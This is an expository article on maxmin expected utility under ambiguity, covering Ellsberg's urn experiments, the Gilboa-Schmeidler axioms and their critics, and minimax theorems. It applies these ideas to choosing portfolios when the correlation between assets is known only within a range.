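# Maxmin choice with an uncertain prior, and portfolios built for the worst-case correlation

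## Choosing when the probabilities are only partly known

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between uncertain options when the decision-maker cannot settle on one probability distribution and works with a set of them. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then chooses the option for which this value is highest. The worst-case mean-variance criterion applies the same idea to investment, ranking portfolios by the lowest value, over the set, of expected return minus a penalty for variance. A standard application is to an investor who knows how two assets behave separately but doesn't know their correlation.

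Both rules depart from expected utility theory, in which the decision-maker has a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world, the prior. An option f leads to some consequence f(s) in each state s, and a utility function u puts a number on every consequence. The expected utility of the option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the prior p:

EU(f) = p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

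The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg, possibly rotten, into an omelette. Suppose a large omelette has utility 10, a small one 8 and a ruined one 0. The cook should crack the egg if the probability that it is fresh is above 0.8. At 0.9, for example, cracking it has an expected utility of 9. Now suppose the cook knows only that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.95. The expected utility of cracking the egg is then somewhere between 7 and 9.5, which could be above or below 8, so the cook can't use expected utility to decide without first choosing a single probability.

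In the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the cook has a probability in mind, whether or not he could state it. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under exactly one prior. The axiom that matters most here is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same consequence in some event, that consequence should not affect the choice between them.

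The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainties come with numerical probabilities and others do not. Decision theorists now call it risk when the decision-maker knows the distribution, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when the decision-maker is unsure which distribution is right. The distinction would not affect the behaviour of a person who always obeyed Savage's axioms.

### Ellsberg's urns

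In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described two cases in which people's choices depend on whether they know the probabilities. The first case has two urns with 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A person chooses between bets that pay $100 if a ball of a given colour is drawn and nothing otherwise.

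Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but prefer to draw from Urn II whether the winning colour is red or black. Let p be the probability that such a person gives to red from Urn I. Because there are only two possible prizes, expected utility depends only on the chance of winning. Preferring Urn II for a bet on red therefore means that p < ½, and preferring it for a bet on black means that 1 − p < ½, or p > ½. No value of p satisfies both. Risk aversion cannot explain these preferences, because the argument does not depend on the shape of the utility function.

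The second case uses only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in unknown proportion. The first choice is between $100 on red and $100 on black, and people usually take red. The second is between $100 on "red or yellow" and $100 on "black or yellow", and people usually take "black or yellow". If b is the probability of black, taking red over black requires b < ⅓. The bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b and the bet on "black or yellow" with probability ⅔, so taking "black or yellow" requires b > ⅓. Again, no prior fits both choices. They violate the sure-thing principle, because the only change from the first choice to the second is that yellow, which paid nothing on either bet, now pays $100 on both.

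People know the odds of the bets they prefer. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the quality of a person's information, meaning how much there is, how reliable it is and whether it all agrees. That quality can vary while the odds stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tennis matches, one between players whom a bettor knows to be evenly matched and one between complete strangers. The bettor may consider both matches even and still bet only on the first. A little evidence may not remove the ambiguity. According to Ellsberg, people kept much the same preferences after seeing two balls from Urn I, one red and one black.

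Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking hypothetical questions of people he met, many of them economists and statisticians, and he gave no counts. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms. A minority preferred the urn with the unknown mixture for both colours. But his point did not depend on exact frequencies. He wanted to know whether reasonable people, once shown that their choices conflicted with the axioms, would correct them as they would a mistake in arithmetic. Some would not, and by his account Savage was one of them.

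### A set of priors

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) derives the maxmin rule from axioms and explains the two-urn pattern, which no single prior can fit. On this account, the person has too little information about the unknown urn to form a single prior, so they treat a set of priors as possible and value each bet at its minimum expected utility over that set.

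In the three-colour urn the set of priors contains every distribution that gives red ⅓, black b and yellow ⅔ − b, with b anywhere from 0 to ⅔. Setting the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0 gives these values:

| Bet | Expected utility when black has probability b | Lowest value over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | ⅓ |
| Black or yellow | ⅔ | ⅔ |

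Red beats black, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow", as in the usual answers. This happens because the minimum falls at a different prior for different bets. Someone valuing the bet on black assumes the urn has no black balls, while someone valuing "red or yellow" assumes it has sixty black balls. A single prior failed because it can't match both assumptions.

A narrower set can produce the same preference. Suppose the probability of red from Urn I runs only from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.4 at worst, against 0.5 in Urn II, so the person still prefers Urn II. Any interval with ½ strictly inside it produces the same pattern. Widening the interval in both directions makes the person willing to accept worse known odds to avoid the ambiguity. With the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the person prefers Urn I only when fewer than 40 of the 100 balls in the known urn are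 winners. Maxmin cannot produce the choices of the minority who like the unknown urn, but the opposite rule, which takes the highest expected utility over the set, can.

Maxmin over priors is easy to confuse with maximin, an older rule that the statistician Abraham Wald brought into decision theory. Wald's maximin uses no probabilities. It ranks options by their worst consequence in any state of the world, so it ranks all of Ellsberg's bets equally, since each can pay nothing. It also ranks a certain $1 above the bet on red, even though a third of the balls pay $100. Maxmin over priors uses the information that a third of the balls are red and values that bet at ⅓. The two rules agree when the set of priors contains every possible distribution, including those that put all the probability on one state. When the set contains a single prior, maxmin over priors is the same as expected utility.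 Gilboa and Schmeidler drew a further connection between the rules. In a statistical problem, the unknown "state" may itself be a probability distribution, and Wald recommended his rule for cases where the experimenter has no prior over those distributions. When the states are distributions, his rule and maxmin over priors are the same calculation.

### Return, risk and correlation

An investor's options are portfolios, and the uncertain quantity is the return, the percentage gain or loss over a period. Portfolio theory in the tradition of Harry Markowitz reduces the distribution of returns to two numbers. The mean, or expected return, μ is the probability-weighted average. The variance σ² is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation, which in finance goes by the name of volatility. If r is the riskless rate, the return on an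 asset that cannot lose, then

Sharpe ratio = (μ − r) / σ,

the expected return above the riskless rate for each unit of volatility. An asset with a mean of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 when the riskless rate is 2 per cent.

With two assets a further number comes in. Their correlation ρ measures how closely the returns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they move in perfect step, at −1 in perfect opposition, and at 0 there is no linear relation between them. Technically it is the covariance, the average product of the two returns' deviations from their means, divided by σ₁σ₂. If the investor puts a share w₁ of her wealth into the first asset and w₂ into the second, with the remainder in the riskless asset, the variance of the portfolio is

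w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂.

Correlation appears only in the last term. It has no effect on the expected return.

If a portfolio is split equally between two assets that both have the figures above, a mean of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, its variance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02ρ, or 0.02(1 + ρ). Its expected return is 8 per cent whatever the value of ρ.

| Correlation | Volatility of the portfolio | Sharpe ratio |
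|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 14.1% | 0.42 |
| −0.5 | 10.0% | 0.60 |

Two assets with a correlation of 1 rise and fall together, so holding the second does not offset losses on the first. At lower correlations, a bad year for one is often a tolerable year for the other, and the portfolio can be less volatile than either asset alone. This reduction in risk is called diversification, and its size depends heavily on the correlation, which the investor has to estimate.

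### Why correlations are hard to estimate

Correlations are hard to estimate partly because of the price data. Ismail and Pham (2017), in *Robust Markowitz mean-variance portfolio selection under ambiguous covariance matrix*, point to asynchronous observations and to lead-lag effects, where one price reacts to news later than another. The London stock market, for instance, usually closes four and a half hours before New York, so two "daily" returns for the same date have only nineteen and a half hours in common. If prices moved evenly round the clock with a true correlation of 0.6, the correlation measured from daily closing prices would be about 0.49. Volatility estimates do not have this problem because they use only one asset's prices. Ismail and Pham also note that correlation estimates approach the true value more slowly than volatility estimates do.

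Ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty. Five years of monthly returns give 60 observations. If the correlation in that sample is 0.5, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.67, assuming returns are normally distributed and independent from month to month.

The number of correlations also grows much faster than the number of assets. A set of n assets has n(n − 1)/2 correlations, one for each pair, so fifty assets have 1,225 and five hundred have 124,750. A year of daily returns on five hundred stocks is about 125,000 figures, or roughly one for each correlation.

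A longer history of returns makes the estimated correlation more accurate only if the true correlation has stayed the same. If it drifts, as when companies change their business or investors start to trade two markets together, the older returns reflect a correlation that no longer holds. The investor has to choose between a short sample with a large error and a long one that may be out of date.

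It is therefore more honest to give a range for the correlation than a single figure. In the resulting problem, an investor can hold one riskless asset and two risky ones. She knows the risky assets' means μ₁ and μ₂ and volatilities σ₁ and σ₂, but she knows only that their correlation lies between a lower and an upper limit, both strictly between −1 and 1. This interval corresponds to the unknown mixture of balls in Ellsberg's urns, and each value in it gives one prior in her set. Ismail and Pham treat a continuous-time version of the same set-up.

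Treating mean returns as known is a strong assumption. With a volatility of 20 per cent, even 25 years of returns leave a standard error of 4 percentage points on an estimated annual mean, which is large compared with an expected return of 8 per cent. But the assumption isolates the effect of the correlation, and it suits an investor whose firm views on returns come from something other than past data.

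She has to choose w₁ and w₂ without knowing ρ, and wants the best balance of expected return and variance that she can count on across the whole interval. The worst-case correlation depends on the portfolio she chooses. In the half-and-half portfolio above, an interval from 0 to 0.6 puts the volatility between 14.1 and 17.9 per cent, and the worst case is the upper limit. If she holds one asset and sells the other short, w₁w₂ is negative, so the variance falls as ρ rises and the worst case is the lower limit.

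## The maxmin expected-utility rule and its axioms

Let C be the set of priors. Maxmin expected utility gives an option f the value

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

and the decision-maker prefers f to g when V(f) is greater than V(g). With the utility of $100 set at 1 and that of nothing at 0, the formula produces the usual choices in both of Ellsberg's cases. Most of the examples below use Urn I, with the probability p of red anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so that a bet on either colour is worth 0.4.

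Many other formulas would fit the usual choices, but the case for this one rests on a theorem. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) listed six axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences, and proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks options by this formula, with one particular set of priors. Anyone who rejects the formula must therefore reject at least one of the axioms.

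### Acts that pay in lotteries

Gilboa and Schmeidler used a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann had introduced in 1963. The states have unknown probabilities, like the results of a horse race, but in each state the decision-maker receives a lottery with known odds, like a bet at roulette. An act assigns one such lottery to every state. For example, an act might roll a die and pay $100 on a six if the ball is red, and pay nothing if it is black.

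The known odds make it possible to mix acts. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives, in each state, f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α. Suppose someone mixes the bets on red and black from Urn I equally. Whichever colour is drawn, one bet wins and the other loses, so the mixture has a known 50 per cent chance of paying $100, even though each bet alone is ambiguous.

We can write an act as a list of its utilities in the different states. With red first, the bet on red is (1, 0), the bet on black is (0, 1) and the equal mixture is (½, ½). A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so all its utilities are equal. When the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the act (x, y) is worth the lower of 0.4x + 0.6y and 0.6x + 0.4y.

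### The four standard axioms

Weak order requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Transitivity means a person who likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, likes f at least as much as h. Completeness means the person can compare any two acts. Completeness is a strong requirement for someone with almost no evidence, and Truman Bewley's rival approach drops it.

Continuity excludes infinitely large differences in value. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse than g. A person who would keep g rather than accept any chance of h, however small, violates the axiom.

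Monotonicity requires that f be at least as good as g whenever f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state. The axiom allows a tie even if f gives a better lottery in some states. In the three-colour urn, where the probability b of black is anywhere from 0 to ⅔, maxmin values both "red" and "red or yellow" at ⅓, although the second bet also pays on yellow. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, describes a stricter version of the rule that breaks such ties. It compares two acts only at the extreme points of the set of priors where their expected utilities differ. The two bets are equally good when b is ⅔, so the stricter rule ignores that prior. When b is 0, "red or yellow" is certain to win and "red" has one chance in three, so the rule picks "red or yellow".

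Non-degeneracy requires only that the person is not indifferent between all acts. If they were, their utility function would be constant and any set of priors would fit their preferences.

### Certainty independence

Ordinary independence is the axiom behind expected utility in this framework. Under it, a person prefers f to g if and only if they prefer αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α between 0 and 1. The usual argument for the axiom is that both mixtures contain the same amount of h, so h should not affect the choice.

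*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple case in which that argument fails. A person who knows nothing about two states may be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the two are symmetrical. Mixing each equally with (1, 0) leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (½, ½), which is free of ambiguity. Independence requires the person to remain indifferent, but the person can reasonably care that only the second mixture is a hedge.

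Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence requires the independence axiom to hold only when h, the act mixed with f and g, is constant. A constant act has the same payoff in every state, so it cannot hedge. Under the maxmin formula, mixing f with a constant act of utility c gives the value αV(f) + (1 − α)c. Mixing f and g with the same constant act therefore preserves their order.

The next table compares the bet on red from Urn I with a lottery that has a known 45 per cent chance of paying $100. The set of priors again runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

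| Each option mixed half and half with | Value of the bet on red | Value of the lottery | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no mixing) | 0.400 | 0.450 | Lottery |
| $100 for certain | 0.700 | 0.725 | Lottery |
| Nothing for certain | 0.200 | 0.225 | Lottery |
| The bet on black from Urn I | 0.500 | 0.425 | Bet on red |

Mixing both options with a certain outcome preserves the preference for the lottery over the bet on red. Mixing both with the bet on black reverses it, because the bet on black hedges the bet on red but adds ambiguity to the lottery. Certainty independence permits this reversal, which ordinary independence rules out.

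Certainty independence still excludes some behaviour that looks reasonable. If p were known to be ½, the bet on red would be worth 0.5, so the person in the table loses 0.1 of utility to ambiguity. In the second and third rows the loss is 0.05, and the axiom requires it to be the same in both. A person who minds ambiguity less when half of the mixture is a sure $100 than when it is nothing violates the axiom. König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023), in *A test of (weak) certainty independence*, found in an experiment that people's choices conflicted with the axiom, and called for models in which the attitude to ambiguity depends on the chances of winning. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, developed one in which the weights on events can change with the act's certainty equivalent, the sure utility that the person finds as good as the act. For an ambiguity-averse person,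 this amounts to a set of priors that can grow or shrink as the options improve.

### Uncertainty aversion

The last axiom requires that if a person finds two acts equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. The maxmin chooser values red and black from Urn I at 0.4 each and their equal mixture at 0.5, and so satisfies the axiom with a strict preference for the mixture. Someone with the single prior p = ½ values all three at 0.5 and also satisfies it. The axiom rules out the minority who like the unknown urn. If such a person values each colour at 0.6, its highest expected utility over the set of priors, they find the mixture, at 0.5, worse than either colour.

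Mixing helps only if the acts do badly under different priors. In the three-colour urn with the widest set of priors, the bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0. An equal mixture of them gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whenever the ball is not red, which is worth ⅓. The bets on "red" and "red or yellow" are each worth ⅓, and their equal mixture is also worth ⅓, because both bets have that value if all sixty of the other balls are black.

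A weaker condition would say only that people prefer unambiguous acts to ambiguous ones. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, point out that the axiom also applies when the mixture is itself ambiguous, so it assumes that a partial hedge can reduce ambiguity without removing it. They consider this reasonable but say they know of no representation for preferences that satisfy the other axioms and only the weaker condition.

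### From the axioms to the set

The proof starts with constant acts. For these acts, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a utility function for lotteries, unique up to the choice of zero and unit. By monotonicity, every other act ranks between the best and worst lotteries it can yield, so by continuity some mixture of those two lotteries is as good as the act. The act's value is defined as the utility of that mixture. Two acts with the same utility in every state must have the same value, so the value is a function I of the list of utilities.

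The axioms restrict the shape of I. Raising the utility in any state cannot lower it. Certainty independence implies that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies I by that number, and that adding a constant c in every state adds c to I. Uncertainty aversion gives

I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

To see why, suppose first that I(a) = I(b). The equal mixture must be at least as good as either, so I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b), and doubling both sides gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If I(a) is larger, adding a constant to b closes the gap, the same argument applies, and the constant can then be subtracted from both sides.

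Gilboa and Schmeidler then find a prior for each list b with a positive value. They compare the set of all lists worth more than 1 with the convex set generated by lists that are at most 1 in every state and lists that are at most b/I(b) in every state. By the properties of I, nothing in the second set is worth more than 1, so the two sets do not overlap. Because both sets are also convex, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that a plane separates them. The plane's coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The expected utility of any act under this distribution is at least as high as its value, and for b the two are equal. The set C consists of these distributions for every b, together with their mixtures and limits. The lowest expected utility over C then equals I.

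In the construction for Urn I, the bet on red, (1, 0), has value 0.4, and the plane through it corresponds to a probability of 0.4 for red. The bet on black, (0, 1), gives a probability of 0.6 for red. Every other act leads to one of these two priors or, if it is constant, to one between them, so C is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

Only one closed and convex set of priors can represent a given person's preferences. If two did, one would contain a prior that the other lacked. A separating hyperplane would then yield an act whose expected utility under that prior was below its minimum over the other set. The act's minimum expected utility would therefore differ between the two sets, and its ranking against some constant act would depend on which set was used.

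Without the requirement that C be convex, different sets of priors could represent the same choices over acts. A person who considers only the priors 0.4 and 0.6 makes the same choices as one who considers the whole interval between them, because an act's expected utility at a prior in between is an average of its values at the two ends, and so is never below the lower of them.

### A version without lotteries

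The Anscombe–Aumann framework makes the proof short, but Alon and Schmeidler (2014), in *Purely subjective Maxmin Expected Utility*, note that it presupposes objective probabilities and a person who maximises expected utility whenever the probabilities are known. In Savage's framework, an act simply pays a prize in each state. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues were the first to derive maxmin in this framework, and Alon and Schmeidler later gave another derivation.

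Without lotteries, nobody can mix acts by tossing a coin, and both of the distinctive axioms refer to mixtures. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues replace them with a way of measuring utility called a standard sequence. Suppose a person is indifferent between these two acts:

- $20 if it rains and $50 if it does not
- $10 if it rains and $64 if it does not

The rise from $50 to $64 in dry weather exactly makes up for the loss of $10 in wet weather. Suppose a rise from $64 to $80 would also exactly make up for that loss. Then the two rises add the same utility for this person, so $64 lies halfway between $50 and $80 in utility. Repeating the step gives a longer sequence of amounts equally spaced in utility. Such sequences make it possible to define an act as halfway between two others in every state, and both axioms can be restated in these terms.

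The ruler works for a maxmin chooser because every act in the sequence pays the smaller sum if it rains. The prior with the highest probability of rain is therefore the worst for all of them, and the person behaves like an expected utility maximiser across these acts. If one act paid the smaller sum if it rained and another paid it if it was dry, the worst prior could change and the steps would no longer be comparable.

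The paper derives the same formula from seven axioms, again with a unique closed and convex set. The theorem holds for two or more states, whereas Savage needed infinitely many. But the prizes have to fill a continuous range, as sums of money do.

### What the set stands for

Both theorems start from preferences and derive a set C that reproduces them. The evidence appears in neither theorem, so neither supports reading C as a list of the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Nehring concludes that a representation theorem redescribes a class of behaviour in convenient mathematics without explaining it. Gilboa and colleagues, including both people who proved the original theorem, agree that C need not match any probabilities given to the decision-maker.

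The set can understate the ambiguity in a person's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks Urn I could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and values an act at 0.6 times its lowest expected utility plus 0.4 times its highest. A bet on either colour is worth 0.4 to them. They rank every act on the two colours exactly as a maxmin chooser with the set from 0.4 to 0.6 does, although they consider the whole range from 0 to 1 possible. The set can also overstate the ambiguity. Someone may be sure that Urn I holds 50 red balls and still value a bet on either colour at 0.4 because they dislike betting on urns in general. Nehring cites formal results by Massimo Marinacci and Marciano Siniscalchi for both possibilities.

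*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) includes the evidence in the model. The decision-maker is told that the true distribution lies in a set P, and ranks pairs of a set and an act. Such a ranking can show that someone would rather bet on red knowing that the urn holds 50 red balls than knowing nothing about it. Under axioms like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the decision-maker maximises the lowest expected utility over a second set of distributions, φ(P), which depends on P.

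Two more axioms place φ(P) inside P. Under the first, when P contains a single distribution, the person maximises expected utility with that distribution. Under the second, if one act is at least as good as another under each distribution in P taken alone, it is at least as good given P as a whole. P then represents the information, and φ represents the person's attitude to its imprecision. φ(P) can range from a single prior, in which case the person maximises expected utility, to all of P. Under one further axiom, one person is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when the first person's φ(P) contains the second's for every P. The comparison holds whatever their utility functions, so it separates the attitude to ambiguity from the attitude to risk.

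The paper also derives a specific form for φ. The person shrinks P towards its Steiner point, which for an interval is the midpoint, and keeps a fraction ε of its width. An act is then worth ε times its lowest expected utility over P plus (1 − ε) times its expected utility at the Steiner point, a formula that Ellsberg had already suggested. For Urn I, P runs from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.2 gives a selected set from 0.4 to 0.6, the interval used so far. If the person learns that the urn holds at least 30 balls of each colour, P shrinks to the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The same ε then gives a selected set from 0.46 to 0.54 and a value of 0.46 for either colour. This change cannot be predicted from the original theorem, which does not connect the set before the news with the set after it.

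Shrinking P towards its centre requires assuming that some single prior is the neutral response to ambiguous evidence, and Nehring denies that such a prior exists. This is an old difficulty with assigning equal probabilities to cases one knows nothing about. Suppose the composition of an urn is entirely unknown. If the states are "red" and "not red", the centre gives red a probability of ½, and with ε = 0.2 the bet on red is worth 0.4. If the states are red, blue and yellow, the centre gives red ⅓, and the same bet is worth about 0.27, although the person is equally ignorant about red in both cases. With ε = 1 the bet is worth 0 under either description.

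Gajdos and colleagues accept that people may respond to the number of colours, so their theory deliberately does not require indifference between a bet on black in an unknown two-colour urn and a bet on red in an unknown four-colour one. This is a fair answer when the list of colours is itself information, as when an experimenter announces it, but it is less convincing when the modeller could as easily have divided the states differently.

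If the person wants choices that depend only on the evidence and stay consistent from one menu to another, Nehring's axioms lead to the minimum over all of P. He rejects the charge that this is paranoid, because the person's belief is the whole set, not the worst prior, which changes from act to act. Even so, he calls the behaviour only "semi-rational", because a choice may depend entirely on one prior at the edge of the set.

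Gilboa and colleagues model the evidence and the decision as separate preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The objective relation follows Bewley's unanimity rule, under which f is at least as good as g only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. This relation satisfies ordinary independence but is incomplete, because it does not rank f and g when the priors disagree about which has the higher expected utility. The subjective relation has to be complete because she eventually has to choose.

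Two conditions connect the relations. Consistency requires her to follow the objective ranking wherever there is one. Caution requires her to find a constant act at least as good as an ambiguous one unless the ambiguous act is objectively at least as good. Together with the basic axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the subjective relation is maxmin with the same utility function and set of priors as the unanimity rule. Uncertainty aversion then follows without a separate axiom.

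The bet on red from Urn I shows why the rule uses the minimum expected utility. Suppose again that the priors put the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. Compared with a lottery that has a 35 per cent chance of paying $100, the bet is better under every prior, so by consistency she takes the bet. If the lottery's chance is 45 per cent, the bet is better under some priors and worse under others, and caution leads her to choose the lottery. She switches at 40 per cent, where the lottery's expected utility equals the bet's lowest expected utility.

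On this account, the set of priors represents a body of evidence if the decision-maker accepts caution. Gilboa and colleagues call caution a demanding assumption and say it is what makes maxmin extreme. Without caution, the set of priors that represents her choices need only be a subset of the one used in the unanimity rule, as in the theory of Gajdos and colleagues. If her choices also satisfy ordinary independence, her set contains only one prior.

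They add that even the larger set depends partly on judgement, because people must decide what counts as hard evidence, much as a statistician must choose a significance level. For the investor with five years of monthly returns, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.28 to 0.67. If she prefers 99 per cent, it widens to 0.21 to 0.71. She could also shrink the 95 per cent interval halfway towards its midpoint, to 0.38 to 0.57.

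## Solving a maxmin problem as a game against nature

The worst prior changes from one option to another, but treating the maxmin problem as a game often avoids a separate search through the priors for every option. The decision-maker picks a strategy x, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks a prior p from the set C to make the decision-maker's expected utility, F(x, p), as low as possible. This doesn't assume that the world is hostile, because the opponent is only a way of describing the minimum in the maxmin formula.

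Suppose an urn holds black and white balls, and the decision-maker knows only that the chance p of drawing black lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She can bet on either colour. Winning has utility 1 and losing 0, so a bet on black has expected utility p and a bet on white has 1 − p. She can also toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on white if it lands tails. She then wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is.

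| Strategy | Value if p = 0.3 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.7 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bet on white | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Max-min and min-max

If the decision-maker moves first and nature replies, the best she can guarantee is the max-min: the highest, over strategies, of the lowest expected utility. If nature has to move first, she gets the min-max: the lowest, over priors, of the highest expected utility she can reach. The max-min never exceeds the min-max. To prove this, take any strategy x and any prior p. Then

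(lowest value of x under any prior) ≤ F(x, p) ≤ (highest value of any strategy under p).

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on p, so the inequality still holds for the x that maximizes the left side and the p that minimizes the right.

The two can differ. Without the coin, the max-min in the example is 0.3. The min-max is 0.5, because someone who knew p would bet on the likelier colour and win with probability at least ½. Now let the decision-maker bet on black with any probability q she likes. Her expected utility is

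F(q, p) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½).

Since p − ½ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, she can be sure of ½ − 0.2·|2q − 1|. That is 0.46 when q is 0.6, and it reaches its maximum of ½ when q is ½, so using a fair coin closes the gap.

### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap always closes when both players have finitely many options and can choose among them at random. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a much more general version. The max-min equals the min-max under these conditions:

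- The strategies form a convex set, the priors form a convex set, and at least one of the two sets is compact (in finitely many dimensions, closed and bounded).
- For every prior and every number c, the strategies worth at least c form a closed convex set.
- For every strategy and every number c, the priors under which it is worth at most c form a closed convex set.

If only one set is compact, the player with the other set may be able to approach the common value but not reach it. If both are compact, a best strategy and a worst prior exist.

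A maxmin problem with finitely many states always meets the theorem's conditions on the priors, because expected utility is linear in the prior and the set C is closed, convex and bounded. If the theorem fails, it is because the strategies don't meet its conditions. For example, the two bets alone do not form a convex set, but randomizing between them with a coin adds the strategies in between.

The order of play can also matter when a player's set of winning replies isn't closed. In Sion's counterexample, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The decision-maker gets 0 if her number is below ½ and nature's is 0, or if hers is at least ½ and nature's is 1. Otherwise she gets 1. Nature can hold her to 0 if it replies to her choice, and she can get 1 if she replies to nature's. Convexity holds throughout, but her winning replies to nature's 1 are the numbers below ½, a set that isn't closed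 because it excludes ½.

With one unknown probability p, a graph is enough to prove the theorem for expected utility. The value of each strategy is a straight line in p. The upper edge of these lines is the most she could earn if she knew p, and it is convex. If its lowest point is inside the interval, either a flat line touches it there or a rising line crosses a falling one, in which case some mixture of the two strategies has a flat line. Either way, she has a strategy that earns the min-max under every prior. If the lowest point is at the left end of the interval, one of the best strategies there has a line that does not fall as p rises, so it earns at least as much everywhere else. The same argument works in reverse at the right end.

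### Saddle points and the least favourable prior

Suppose the theorem holds with common value v. Let x\* be a maxmin strategy and p\* a prior that attains the min-max. This p\* is the least favourable prior, the one under which even the best strategy does worst. Because x\* earns at least v under every prior and no strategy earns more than v under p\*, F(x\*, p\*) must equal v. It follows that

F(x, p\*) ≤ F(x\*, p\*) ≤ F(x\*, p) for every strategy x and every prior p in C.

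A pair with this property is a saddle point. The first inequality makes the maxmin strategy a best reply to p\*, so a person who maximised expected utility with that single prior could also choose it. Conversely, the strategy in any saddle point is a maxmin strategy, since it guarantees F(x\*, p\*) and no other strategy can guarantee more, because none earns more under p\*.

At the saddle point in the example, the bettor tosses a fair coin to choose a colour, and the prior probability of black is 0.5. This least favourable prior is inside the interval, although the worst prior is 0.3 for a bet on black and 0.7 for a bet on white. A prior of 0.3 is bad only for someone committed to black, because anyone who knew it would bet on white and win 70 per cent of the time. At 0.5, either bet wins only half the time. If the interval ran from 0.55 to 0.7, the least favourable prior would be 0.55, and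 the bettor would bet on black.

It can be easier to find this prior first and then the strategy. The decision-maker works out the highest expected utility she could get under each prior, finds the prior for which it is lowest, and then looks for her strategy among the best replies to that prior. The first step is an ordinary problem with known probabilities, which often has a textbook formula. The second is manageable because the highest attainable expected utility is a convex function of the prior, so any local minimum is a global one. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) develops this method for statistical problems.

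This approach saves a lot of work when strategies are complicated and there are few unknowns. In *Portfolio diversification and model uncertainty*, Pham, Wei and Zhou (2018) study an investor who trades continuously and is unsure of both mean returns and correlations. Each of her strategies is a complete trading plan, but Pham, Wei and Zhou reduce the search for the best one to minimising a risk premium over the unknown parameters.

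When the least favourable prior has only one best reply, that reply must be the maxmin strategy, but when it has several, some may not be maxmin. At a prior of 0.5, for example, betting on black, betting on white and tossing a coin of any bias to choose between them are all best replies, but only the fair coin guarantees 0.5. The fair coin earns the same under every prior, and Grünwald and Dawid call such a strategy an equalizer rule. An equalizer rule that is also a best reply to some prior in the set is always a maxmin strategy.

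A prior can explain a single maxmin choice, but no prior can explain the choices in Ellsberg's urns together, because the least favourable prior depends on the menu. A maxmin chooser offered a bet on black or a lottery with a known 45 per cent chance of winning takes the lottery, as would someone whose prior probability of black is at most 0.45. She also takes the lottery over a bet on white, but a prior can explain that choice only if it puts the probability of black at 0.55 or more.

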